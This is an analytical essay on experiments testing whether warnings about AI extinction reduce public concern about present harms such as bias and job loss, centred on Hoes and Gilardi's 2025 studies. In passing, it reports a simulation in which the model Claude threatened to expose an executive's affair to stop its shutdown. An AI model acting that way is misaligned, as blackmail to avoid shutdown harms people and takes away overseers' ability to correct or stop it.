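The main test of the distraction hypothesis is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2025. In three preregistered experiments, a total of 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom read a few news headlines about AI, or none, and then rated a number of things AI might do. If people who had just read about extinction gave lower ratings to bias, misinformation and job loss, that would suggest crowding out, while higher ratings would suggest spillover.

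Hoes and Gilardi set out to test a claim from the 2023 debate, for which they cite *Nature*'s editorial and Hanna and Bender's article. The headlines in the experiments match narratives about AI that Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and three colleagues described in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2024. According to the University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024), that article identified four narratives. One is that future systems could escape human control, with catastrophic results. Another, which its supporters call effective accelerationism, is that AI should be developed rapidly because its benefits outweigh its risks, which they see as minimal. The third is that attention should go to current threats such as deepfakes, and the fourth, a "balanced" narrative, is that policies should cover both existential and immediate risks.

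In their experiments, Hoes and Gilardi used separate headlines about existential risk, present harms (which they call "immediate risks") and AI's benefits. They used none for the balanced narrative, so no participant read about extinction and biased software together, as a regular newspaper reader often would.

### Four groups of respondents

Hoes and Gilardi recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced each sample for gender and political ideology. Nobody could take part in more than one of the studies. The questions changed as they went along:

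| Study | Date | Respondents | Ratings with published results | Statements each person rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 1, 2024 | 3,000 US | Capability (1 to 5) | One per category, picked at random |
| 2 | May 21, 2024 | 1,500 US, 1,500 UK | Likelihood and impact (1 to 10) | One per category, picked at random |
| 3 | June 13, 2024 | 4,800 US | Capability (1 to 5 and 1 to 10), likelihood and impact (1 to 10) | All, in random order |

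Each study had four groups. Participants in three of them read five headlines, each followed by lead text as in a newspaper. One group read only about AI's existential risks, one only about its present harms, and one only about the benefits of its capabilities. The control group saw no headlines. If the groups were the same size, each had about 750 people in Studies 1 and 2 and about 1,200 in Study 3.

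Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and their lead texts in the style of the *New York Times*. Without this step, a warning of extinction might have come from a tabloid and a report on biased algorithms from a left-leaning broadsheet, and readers might have reacted to the tone or the politics. The rewriting made what each group read differ mainly in content, but it also removed some of the alarm that comes from how a newspaper tells a real extinction story.

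Comparing the extinction group with a control group that read nothing cannot separate the effect of reading about extinction from the effect of spending a minute or two on any news about AI. If reading any five news items about AI, even cheerful ones about new medicines, made people rate everything AI might do a little higher, the extinction headlines would appear to raise concern about present harms even though their subject had no effect. The group with positive headlines provides a check, since its members also read AI news but no warnings.

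Before collecting data, Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses: 18 for Study 1, 27 for Study 2 and 24 for Study 3. Each set included the distraction hypothesis. Across the studies they measured 19 outcomes, including belief in conspiracies, feelings toward AI, support for AI policies, and whether respondents would sign a petition for responsible AI development. They also asked how important other societal issues were, which is relevant to the complaint by Richards and colleagues that fear of AI would draw attention from problems such as the climate. The short article gives results only for the capability, likelihood and impact ratings.

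Respondents also ranked the outcomes by impact in Studies 1 and 2, and by likelihood in Study 2. The main analysis left out these rankings, which was sensible for a test of the distraction hypothesis because one outcome can move up a ranking only if another moves down.

### Capability, likelihood and impact

In Study 1, respondents rated how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing the described issue" (the capability rating). Hoes and Gilardi later considered this a poor measure because it might mix up how probable an outcome is with how much it would matter.

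The wording also leaves unclear whether respondents should rate if an outcome is possible or how likely it is. Two people who agree that nuclear weapons could end civilization but probably won't might still answer the same question about those weapons differently. One might focus on the word "capable" and answer 5 out of 5, while the other focuses on "will cause" and answers 2. If a person's rating goes up after she reads a headline, she may have come to expect the outcome, or she may only have learned that it is possible.

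For Study 2, Hoes and Gilardi therefore wrote two new questions. For the likelihood rating, they asked how likely respondents thought each outcome was to occur "within the next ten years". For the impact rating, they asked, "How significant would be the impact of each outcome, if it were to occur?" In Study 3 they used both alongside the original capability question, partly to repeat the earlier tests and partly because the first two studies had left them unsure how far people distinguished between capability, likelihood and impact.

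They also changed how many statements each person rated. In Studies 1 and 2, one person might rate a statement about job loss while another in the same group rated one about misinformation. Because statements were assigned at random, the comparison between groups is still fair, but each answer depends partly on which statement the person received, and this adds chance variation. In Study 3 everyone rated the full set, so an average over several statements could measure each person's view of present harms.

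A factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together, put existential risks and present harms in separate groups. Hoes and Gilardi take this as evidence that respondents see the two as distinct, which justifies scoring them separately. The result doesn't test Kasirzadeh's argument that present harms might accumulate into an existential catastrophe, because respondents could be wrong to see the two dangers as unrelated.

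Hoes and Gilardi write of "concerns" and "worries", but none of their three ratings measures how worried people are. Participants rated what AI could do, what it will do and how much that would matter. Like the British climate surveys during the pandemic, the ratings are therefore only an indirect test of the finite pool of worry. They are a better test of the contrast effect described in the BMJ, because rating a harm's impact is close to rating how serious it is.

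### How to read the coefficients

Hoes and Gilardi analyzed the ratings with linear regressions. For a design like theirs, the simplest regression is

rating = a + b × E + c × H + d × B + error,

where E is 1 for people who read the extinction headlines and 0 for everyone else, and H and B do the same for headlines about present harms and benefits. Someone in the control group has a zero for all three, so a is the control group's average rating. The coefficient b is then the number of points by which the extinction group's average is higher than the control group's, or lower if b is negative.

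A coefficient of 0.25 on a five-point scale means that the average rating was a quarter of a point higher. This could happen if everyone's opinion shifted slightly, or if one reader in four moved up a point, say from "3" to "4", and the rest answered as they would have anyway. The distance from the bottom of the scale to the top is four points, so 0.25 is about 6 percent of it. The same coefficient on a scale from 1 to 10, which spans nine points, would be less than 3 percent. The table below includes this percentage because the scales differ.

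A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the headlines had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if P is below 0.05. With 69 hypotheses, about three results would pass that test by chance even if no headline had affected anyone (69 × 0.05 = 3.45). Adjusted P values are higher than raw ones to allow for this. A value of 0.00 is rounded and means less than 0.005.

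These are the effects of the extinction headlines that Hoes and Gilardi report:

| Rating | Study | Scale | Coefficient | Percent of scale | Raw P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Existential risks** | | | | | | |
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | 0.28 | 7.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | 0.25 | 6.3 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | 0.31 | 3.4 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| **Present harms** | | | | | | |
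| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | 0.18 | 4.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | 0.12 | 3.0 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | 0.14 | 1.6 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | −4.7 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | 0.11 | 1.2 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | 0.36 | 4.0 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | 0.07 | 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

### Effects on existential risk

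The extinction headlines made people more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. On the five-point scale, the increase was nearly the same in Study 1 and Study 3, which took place four months apart with different participants, and it remained significant after adjustment in both. The increase was weaker on the ten-point scale.

However, all of this evidence comes from the capability rating. Hoes and Gilardi report no coefficients for the likelihood or impact of existential risks. Readers may have come away thinking a catastrophe was more probable, or only that it was possible, which is a weaker reason to worry. The capability question can't separate these reactions, and it is also the question whose meaning Hoes and Gilardi doubted.

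### Effects on present harms

In Study 1, the extinction headlines also raised the capability rating for present harms, by 0.18 points, whereas the distraction hypothesis predicts a fall. The increase was about two thirds as large as the one for existential risks, and it remains clearly significant after adjustment. Taken alone, Study 1 is good evidence of spillover.

Study 3 gives weaker support for spillover. On the same five-point scale the rise was 0.12, with a raw P value of 0.02 and an adjusted one of 0.22. The adjustment may be too severe, because it protects against picking one lucky result out of many, and Study 3 was retesting an effect already seen in Study 1. Judged by the raw value, Study 3 replicates that effect at a smaller size. But the ten-point version of the question showed no significant rise, so it is reasonable to suspect spillover, but the evidence doesn't establish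 it.

If it did occur, the ratings of AI's benefits could help show whether it came about through mood or reasoning. A gloomy reader should expect fewer benefits, while a reader newly impressed by AI's power should expect more. Hoes and Gilardi collected these ratings but reported effects only on risks.

The only evidence for the distraction hypothesis is in Study 2. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. As a share of the scale, this shift is larger than most of the others in the table. The adjusted P value is 0.051, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05, and Hoes and Gilardi call the result a trend. Because 0.051 is nearly the same strength of evidence as 0.049, the result deserves about as much weight as one just below the threshold.

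This is also the result we would expect from the contrast effect. The headlines that lowered the impact rating in Study 2 raised the likelihood rating by 0.36 points, though the rise is far from significant after adjustment. If both shifts were real, readers thought present harms such as biased software were slightly more likely but slightly less serious, because they were comparing them with human extinction.

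It is unclear whether such readers would be less concerned overall. As an invented example, suppose the control group rates a present harm 7 for both likelihood and impact. The two shifts would put the extinction group's ratings at 7.36 and 6.58. If concern works like likelihood multiplied by impact, it barely changes, from 49 to about 48.4. If it depends mostly on how serious people think the harm is, it falls. The multiplication is only a rough guide, because the ratings are not probabilities or amounts of damage.

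In Study 3, with 1,800 more respondents, neither shift reappeared. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.11 points higher and their likelihood 0.07 points higher, differences that could easily be due to chance. The simplest explanation is that the fall in Study 2 was also partly or wholly due to chance, as occasionally happens in a project with so many tests.

The studies also differed in ways that might matter. Half the respondents in Study 2 were British, while everyone in Study 3 was American. A less obvious difference is the number of statements about existential risk that people rated. The control group in Study 2 rated only one, but everyone in Study 3 rated all of them, so even people who had read no headlines encountered a series of AI catastrophes in the questionnaire. If thinking about extinction makes other harms look small, it may have done so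 in both groups in Study 3, which would have reduced the difference between them. This is a guess, but a later experiment could test it by asking about present harms before mentioning extinction.

Of the seven coefficients for present harms, six are positive and one is negative. Most are too small to distinguish from zero, and they are not independent, since several come from the same people. Still, if extinction headlines consistently reduced concern about present harms, more than one coefficient should have been negative.

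*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues from the article's graph that the extinction headlines clearly increased concern about present harms, at least as much as the headlines about those harms did. "Clearly" is too strong, because the graph shows Study 3, where none of the increases is significant after adjustment. Still, if five headlines about bias and misinformation do little to raise people's ratings of those harms, the ratings may be hard to change in either direction with a few headlines on any subject.

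A commenter under the post pointed out that the finding covers only one direction. Headlines about present harms might reduce concern about extinction even if extinction headlines don't reduce concern about present harms. The experiments could test this, because people who had read about present harms also rated existential risks, but Hoes and Gilardi report coefficients only for the extinction headlines.

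### Which risks people rated higher

Respondents rated present harms well above existential risks to begin with. In Study 3, they thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so within ten years. They also rated AI's benefits above existential risks on both questions. They rated the impact of all three categories about equally, which is surprising because existential risks include human extinction. Reading warnings about extinction did not change the order, and Hoes and Gilardi write that present harms persisted as "top priorities."

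Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are much more concerned about present harms than about existential risks. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* objects that the ratings show only that people think existential risks are less likely. The criticism is fair, because someone can believe that a house fire is much less likely than a burst pipe and still worry more about the fire.

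The pattern also depends on who was in the sample. This matters less for the effects of the headlines, which were measured by comparing randomly assigned groups. People who take paid online surveys may know more about AI than their neighbors, or have more reason to fear for their jobs, and balancing the sample for gender and ideology does not correct for that. The University of Zurich's press release about the research, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, begins with what "most people" think, which is a broader claim than these samples can support.

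### How the authors state their conclusion

Hoes and Gilardi state their conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. In the title, they flatly deny that existential risk narratives distract from immediate harms. In the abstract, they similarly write that the narratives raise concern about catastrophe "without diminishing the significant worries respondents express for immediate harms". Hoes wrote in a social media post, reproduced in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, that people consistently put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". The LessWrong author disliked the phrase but noted that it made the finding more credible, since a researcher who talks this way about extinction has no obvious wish to find that warnings about it are harmless.

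Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present ...". Gilardi added that public debate should not be "either-or" and that people need to understand both kinds of danger. His recommendation about how to conduct the debate does not depend on what the experiments found.

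Some readers thought the result settled the psychological part of the dispute. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had once made the distraction argument, called the paper a good opportunity to admit he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year before it came out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, treats the finding as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals but leaves open the effect on funding and regulation.

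Hoes and Gilardi word their conclusion most cautiously in the results section, right after the coefficients, where they write that they "do not find consistent evidence that existential risk narratives systematically distract" people from prioritizing immediate harms. Their results support this wording best. It is consistent with the fall in impact ratings in Study 2, and it claims less than the title, which would be justified only if the studies were precise enough to have detected any distraction large enough to matter.

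## How much the null results rule out

A result that isn't statistically significant can mean that there was no effect, or that there was one and the study was too imprecise to detect it. The P value alone doesn't distinguish the two. For *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) read the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten journals. They estimate that 76 to 85 percent of psychology articles that discuss a nonsignificant finding treat it as the absence of an effect, and that only 4 to 8 percent explicitly raise the possibility that the effect exists and the study missed it.

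The phrase "do not distract" in Hoes and Gilardi's title claims that there is no effect. To judge that claim, a reader needs the confidence intervals around the coefficients, which show how large a fall in concern could have gone undetected. Readers can estimate these intervals from the published figures.

### The size of fall that Study 3 could have missed

*How to obtain the confidence interval from a P value* (Altman and Bland, 2011) describes the steps. The P value gives z, the number of standard errors between the estimate and zero. Dividing the estimate by z gives the standard error, which is used to calculate the interval.

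In Study 3, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.11 points higher than the control group did, with P = 0.45. That P value corresponds to z = 0.755, so

standard error ≈ 0.11 / 0.755 ≈ 0.146

95 percent interval ≈ 0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146 ≈ −0.18 to 0.40.

The same steps give intervals for the other ratings of present harms in Study 3. All the intervals are approximate because the published figures are rounded to two decimal places.

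| Rating of present harms | Scale | Effect | P | Standard error | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | 1 to 10 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.15 | −0.18 to 0.40 |
| Likelihood | 1 to 10 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.13 | −0.18 to 0.32 |
| Capability | 1 to 10 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.39 |
| Capability | 1 to 5 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.22 |

The largest fall in concern within any of these intervals is 0.18 points, or 2 percent of the scale's range. A fall of that size would occur if roughly one reader in six lowered their rating by a point and the rest didn't change theirs. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that the warnings make bias and job loss look trivial, but they are consistent with a slight loss of concern.

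A likelihood ratio makes the contrast sharper. It compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025), a guide for biologists, cites a rule of thumb that a ratio of 8 is moderately strong evidence and 32 is strong. Study 3's result for the impact rating is more than 500 times as probable if the headlines had no effect as it is if they lowered the rating by 0.42 points, the fall seen in Study 2. The ratio is about 7 for a fall of 0.2 points and only about 2 for a fall of 0.1.

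Before researchers can conclude that any effect is too small to matter, they have to decide how large an effect would matter. In Halsey's example, a biologist decides in advance to ignore any difference in a deer's heart rate below 10 beats per minute, because her estimates have an error of about that size. She can then use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out anything larger. Many published null results would fail such a test. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, re-examined 15 null results from a project that repeated experiments in cancer biology. The project had counted 11 as successfully replicated because neither the original nor the repeat was statistically significant. Even with a generous margin for what counted as small, only 4 of the 15 pairs of studies showed that any effect was small.

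Hoes and Gilardi don't state in the article how large a fall in concern would have to be to matter, and a threshold chosen after seeing the data is open to dispute. Readers can still apply their own. Because the distraction hypothesis predicts only a fall, a one-sided test is enough, and at the conventional 5 percent level it uses the lower end of a 90 percent confidence interval. For the impact rating in Study 3, that lower end is about −0.13, so the study rules out a fall of 0.2 points but not one of 0.1.

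These intervals are also wider than expected for 4,800 respondents. With 1,200 people in each group, a standard error of 0.146 would require a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. The largest possible on this scale, with half the people answering 1 and half answering 10, is 4.5. The figures would make more sense if each respondent answered only one of the four versions of the questions in the table. Each group would then have had about 300 people per version, and the standard deviation would be about 1.8 points, which is ordinary. Hoes and Gilardi don't describe such a split, so this is only an inference. If it is right, a fall of 0.18 points is a tenth of a standard deviation, at the edge of what researchers usually consider negligible, and the evidence on each rating comes from far fewer people than the total of 10,800.

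### The fall in Study 2

The fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 has an unadjusted P value below 0.005, so z is above 2.8 and the standard error is below 0.15. A standard error of 0.15 would give a 95% confidence interval from −0.71 to −0.13, and a smaller one would give a narrower interval. The interval therefore clearly excludes zero before any adjustment for the number of tests.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method, a common way to adjust for many tests, multiplies the smallest P value by the number of tests, the second smallest by half that number, the third smallest by a third of it, and so on. The published values fit this method, applied to each study separately. A raw P value of 0.03 in Study 2 became 0.37, while a raw value of 0.04 in Study 3 became 0.25, and a single correction across all 69 hypotheses could not have reversed their order. If the fall in impact had the smallest P value of the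 27 hypotheses in Study 2, as the other figures suggest, its raw P value was about 0.0019 (the adjusted value of 0.051 divided by 27), and its standard error was about 0.135.

If no headline had any effect, the chance that at least one of 27 independent tests would give a P value as low as 0.0019 would be about one in 20. Across all 69 tests it would be about one in eight, so the result could be due to chance. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered the distraction hypothesis in advance, and it is the subject of their article. A reader interested only in that hypothesis would count two tests in Study 2, one for likelihood and one for impact, and doubling 0.0019 to correct for both gives a P value of about 0.004. The evidence therefore looks stronger to someone asking whether the extinction headlines lowered ratings of present harms than to someone asking whether any headline had any effect.

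It is tempting to say that Study 3 contradicts Study 2 because one result was significant and the other wasn't. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2019), in *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*, explains why that comparison is unreliable. Two runs of an identical experiment can easily give P values of 0.005 and 0.2, because the underlying estimates are only 1.1 standard errors apart once the uncertainty in both is counted. The right comparison is between the estimates themselves. Here they differ by 0.53 points (from −0.42 to 0.11), and the standard error of the difference is

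√(0.135² + 0.146²) ≈ 0.20.

The gap between the impact results is therefore about 2.7 standard errors. If the true effect were the same in both studies, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. This somewhat overstates the evidence for a real difference, because we singled out this gap for being the largest. The likelihood ratings from the two studies differ by only 0.29 points, well within chance. Still, chance doesn't easily explain the gap in the impact results, so the differences between the studies are worth examining.

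The British half of Study 2 could explain the whole gap only if the American half responded as the Americans in Study 3 did, with a rise of 0.11, and the British lowered their ratings by about 0.95 points, for an average of −0.42. That drop is over 10 percent of the scale, a larger shift than the headlines produced in ratings of the danger they were about. National differences may have contributed something, but such a large difference between two English-speaking countries would be strange. Hoes and Gilardi have deposited their data in the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, so anyone can compare the two halves of Study 2.

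Participants in Study 2 each rated one statement instead of all of them, which made the answers noisier, but the standard error already accounts for that. If both studies used the same statements, this difference shouldn't shift the average either, unless seeing some statements changes how people rate the others. For example, the full list of catastrophes could have made bias look small even to Study 3's control group. Because Study 3 showed the statements in random order, analyzing only the first statement each person rated would test this. If the fall reappears among people who rated a present harm first, seeing the other statements probably masked it; otherwise, chance becomes the better explanation.

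Combining the studies doesn't settle the matter. The standard method, a fixed-effect average, weights each estimate by one over its squared standard error, so the more precise study counts for more. The result depends on Study 2's standard error:

| Standard error assumed for Study 2 | Combined effect on impact rating | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.150 (the most the P value allows) | −0.15 | −0.35 to 0.06 |
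| 0.135 (implied by the adjusted P value) | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.02 |
| 0.120 | −0.21 | −0.39 to −0.02 |

The combined effect is slightly negative in every case, but it excludes zero only if the standard error is below about 0.13, just under the most likely value. Pawel and colleagues warn that a nonsignificant average, like a nonsignificant study, does not prove that there is no effect, and this average is compatible with a larger fall than Study 3 alone is. Fixed-effect averaging also assumes that both studies measured the same true effect, which is doubtful given how far apart their results are. A method that lets the effect vary between studies gives an interval of roughly −0.7 to 0.4, which is too wide to be of much use. The title's flat denial therefore goes beyond the evidence on the impact rating, though the evidence for a fall is also weak.

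### Whether the ratings could have moved

Respondents rated present harms fairly highly even without reading any headlines, so the top of the scale may have hidden some changes in their concern. A ceiling mainly hides increases, which makes spillover harder to detect than crowding out, the decrease that the distraction hypothesis predicts. It can hide a few decreases as well. Someone who would give job loss a 12 if the scale went that high has to answer 10, and she will still answer 10 after her concern slips to 10.5. That would weaken the results only if a great many people were at the very top, and the capability rating in Study 1 still had room to rise.

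A more serious problem is that the questions may be too insensitive to detect a change in concern. Drug trials sometimes give one group a medicine already known to work, to confirm that the measurements can detect an improvement. The headlines about present harms could serve the same purpose here. If reading about biased software doesn't raise people's ratings of biased software, then the failure of extinction headlines to lower those ratings is weak evidence that nobody was distracted. Hoes and Gilardi report no coefficient for that comparison. Extinction headlines did change answers to the capability question about existential risks, but the paper reports no similar check for likelihood or impact, where the case against distraction is least secure.

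The best reply is that opinions about bias and job loss may have been stable because people had already heard plenty about them. Five more headlines would then add little, whereas extinction was less familiar and left more room for persuasion. Settled opinions would also be hard to displace, as Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion requires. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that public concern rises when a message is about nearby harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Some texts about present harms could evidently still move its respondents, so the headlines' lack of effect might be due as much to the choice of headlines or questions as to the firmness of people's views.

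### A few headlines and a blank control

Participants in these experiments read a single set of five headlines with their lead texts, whereas critics in 2023 were complaining about months of news coverage, speeches and open letters. Such brief exposure can produce a small effect, which the intervals cannot exclude.

However, the dose was strong enough to change what people thought about extinction, so we can check whether concern about present harms fell in exchange. On Study 3's ten-point capability scale, the headlines raised the rating for existential risks by 0.31 points. If concern had shifted one-for-one, the rating for present harms should have fallen by about 0.31, but the interval for its change goes no lower than −0.11. On the five-point scale, the rating for existential risks rose by 0.25 points, and the interval for present harms includes no fall at all. The gains are themselves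 uncertain, and capability isn't the same as worry, but a one-for-one trade looks very unlikely at this dose.

That conclusion may not hold for people who see the warnings many times. If people can only worry so much and haven't yet reached that limit, the first few headlines would not reduce their concern about present harms, even if the hundredth did. People could also get used to the warnings and stop reacting to them. Only an experiment that showed people the warnings repeatedly over weeks could distinguish these possibilities.

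Stronger exposures do exist. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who completed both surveys, the median estimate afterwards of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment was 70 percent. They had chosen to attend, and there was no randomly assigned control group. The survey measured that probability, respondents' confidence in their estimates and how high a priority they thought the risk should be worldwide. A much stronger test of whether extinction warnings distract from present harms would add a few questions about wrongful arrests or misinformation to a survey like this, and invite a random half of the people who wanted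 to attend.

The control group read nothing, so a general effect of reading AI news could also hide a distraction effect. Suppose any AI news raises every rating by 0.2 points, while the subject of extinction lowers ratings of present harms by 0.1 points. The extinction group would still rate present harms 0.1 points higher than the control group. The group that read about AI's benefits is an imperfect check, because cheerful news might itself reduce concern. An article about AI that mentioned neither harms nor benefits, or one about an unrelated subject, would have been a better control.

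There is also a case for comparing the extinction group with the group that read about present harms. Critics who say that talk of extinction distracts often mean that it displaces discussion of present harms. A newspaper that runs a story about killer machines, for example, may have dropped one about tenants whom an algorithm turned down. The loss is then whatever concern the missing story would have created. Hoes and Gilardi's design allows this comparison, though they report only the one with the control group. It would show a loss whenever the present-harm headlines raised concern about present harms more than the extinction headlines did, even if the extinction headlines lowered nobody's concern.

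### Rankings, other issues and petitions

The critics' argument about priorities could be right even if ratings showed a precise null result, because a respondent can rate both misinformation and extinction 9 out of 10, while a minister with time for only one bill has to choose between them. Asking respondents to rank the risks would force a similar choice, but it couldn't show that anyone's concern had fallen, since one risk can only move up a ranking if another moves down.

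Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings but don't report the results, which would show what moves down the list when extinction moves up. If it is mostly AI's benefits, critics who say extinction warnings distract from present harms have little to complain about.

They also do not report the answers to the question about other societal issues, the only question about problems outside AI. If ratings for those issues fell among people who had read about extinction, while ratings for present harms held steady, that would suggest that the warnings reduce concern about problems outside AI rather than about AI's present harms, which is where critics expected the drop. If ratings for the other issues rose, a likely cause would be that the reading had put people in a gloomy mood.

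The article also omits the results of the petition for responsible AI development. Signing it took a little more commitment than clicking on a number, so signatures may be closer to the public pressure that critics fear losing. But "responsible AI" covers both kinds of danger, so we can't tell whether someone who signs after reading about extinction is thinking of rogue machines, biased software or both. An experiment could separate these concerns by offering two petitions, one for audits of hiring software and one for limits on the most advanced systems, and letting each participant sign only one.

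### The reverse effect

Hoes and Gilardi plot the average ratings of all four groups in Study 3 but give no coefficient for the effect of present-harm headlines on concern about extinction. Judging the effect by eye from the graph would be unreliable, because two groups' 95 percent intervals can overlap somewhat even when the difference between them is statistically significant.

One concern may influence another differently than the other influences it, as Sotis found for concern about the economy and the environment. With AI, a reader who has just learned how often face recognition software misidentifies people may find it harder to believe that such technology could take over the world. Another may conclude that companies unable to prevent wrongful arrests can hardly be trusted with more powerful technology.

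If warnings about present harms lowered ratings of existential risk, people who warn of extinction would also have reason to complain of distraction. If they raised those ratings, the case for spillover would be stronger, because each kind of warning would be raising concern about the other kind of risk, and Study 1's result would be harder to attribute to something peculiar about extinction headlines.

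## Other experiments with catastrophic messages about AI

The University of Zurich called Hoes and Gilardi's experiments the first to provide systematic data on whether apocalyptic warnings make people less aware of present threats. As of early December 2026, no other researchers appear to have published a direct replication, with the same headlines and questions but new participants. The closest is Study 3, in which Hoes and Gilardi repeated some of their own earlier tests.

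Other researchers have shown people frightening texts about AI for purposes other than testing crowding out. A direct test has to randomly assign some people to read an extinction narrative that leaves out present harms, and then ask everyone how concerned they are about those harms. None of these experiments does both, but some are similar enough to a direct test to be useful.

### Readers of a "Doomsday" packet

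The most informative of these experiments is a small part of a project on a different subject. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether descriptions in which AI "thinks" and "decides" change people's views of it, and found that they hardly do. Between January and May 2026, 815 Americans with no background in computer science answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Most read neutral explanations of chatbots or of the systems that recommend films and products. To check that a single sitting could change anyone's views at all, Hou and colleagues gave 97 people a packet called "Doomsday".

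This packet contained excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, the *New York Times* article on Hinton's departure from Google, and a report by Anthropic on a simulation in which its model Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. It was much longer than five headlines. Participants in the project took 38 minutes on average to finish, and Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right.

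Afterwards, the 97 readers rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower on a five-point scale (10 percent of the scale), and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points (8 percent). Their average answer to six questions about AI replacing human workers did not change, and Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 7.01 in favor of no change.

A Bayes factor is a kind of likelihood ratio for cases where researchers don't know exactly what effect to expect. Under one of the two hypotheses, they consider a range of possible effects and average the likelihood of the data over that range. Hou and colleagues used a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation τ equal to one eighth of the scale's width. For questions with answers scored 0 or 1, τ is 0.125, so the curve puts about two thirds of its weight on effects smaller than 12.5 percentage points in either direction.

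If s is the standard error of the measured change, and z is the number of standard errors between that change and zero, the Bayes factor in favor of no change is approximately

√(1 + τ²/s²) × exp(−(z²/2) × τ²/(τ² + s²)).

The square root grows as the measurement becomes more precise, and the exponential shrinks as the result moves away from zero. For the questions about replacing workers, z is about 0.13, and the published figures imply a standard error of about 0.018. The formula then gives roughly 7, so the data are about seven times as probable if the packet changed nothing as if it had an effect in the expected range. Someone who had considered the two equally likely beforehand should now be about 88 percent sure that nothing changed.

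Hou and colleagues follow the convention that a Bayes factor between 3 and 10 is moderate evidence and one above 10 is strong. The Bayes factor in favor of a change is about 147,000 for the fall in the rating of AI's effect on society and 37 for the fall in confidence in safety testing.

Unlike a P value, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that an effect is absent, but its value depends on how large an effect the researchers expected. If Hou and colleagues had halved τ, the same answers about replacing workers would have given a Bayes factor of about 3.6. With a quarter of the original τ, it would have been about 2, which they would call inconclusive. The result is good evidence against a change of 10 percentage points, but it doesn't rule out a change of 2 or 3 points.

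The six questions also mix predictions about AI with preferences about using it. Participants said whether AI would match human doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, whether they would rather have an AI doctor or teacher, whether AI would put human experts out of a job, and whether it could substitute for human company. A frightened reader might come to think AI is more capable but want less to do with it, and an average of the six answers would hide both reactions. Something like this may have happened, since the share who would rather have an AI doctor fell by 6 percentage points, while the share who thought AI would put human experts out of a job rose by 9.

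That second question comes closest to asking about a present harm, and the answers moved in the direction opposite to what the distraction hypothesis predicts. The evidence is weak, because the Bayes factor in favor of a change was 2.6 and the P value of 0.03 was for one of 13 outcomes.

Hou and colleagues compared the 97 readers only with their own earlier answers. Without a control group, some of the change could have come from answering a second time, or from guessing what the researchers hoped to find. However, they had assigned people to the packets at random, so the four groups that read neutral articles can serve as a comparison that the paper doesn't make:

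| Average change after reading | Doomsday packet | Four neutral packets |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society (higher is better) | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Confidence in safety testing | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Concern about losing control of AI | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |
| AI will replace human workers (six questions, 0 to 1) | 0.00 | −0.01 to +0.02 |
| AI will put human experts out of a job (0 to 1) | +0.09 | −0.03 to +0.04 |

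Compared with everyone else, people who read the Doomsday packet probably became more worried about losing control of AI, even though their agreement with statements about that risk fell slightly. The statements used after the reading were more extreme than those used before it, such as that humans might be unable to turn advanced systems off. Agreement fell in every group, and it fell least among the Doomsday readers.

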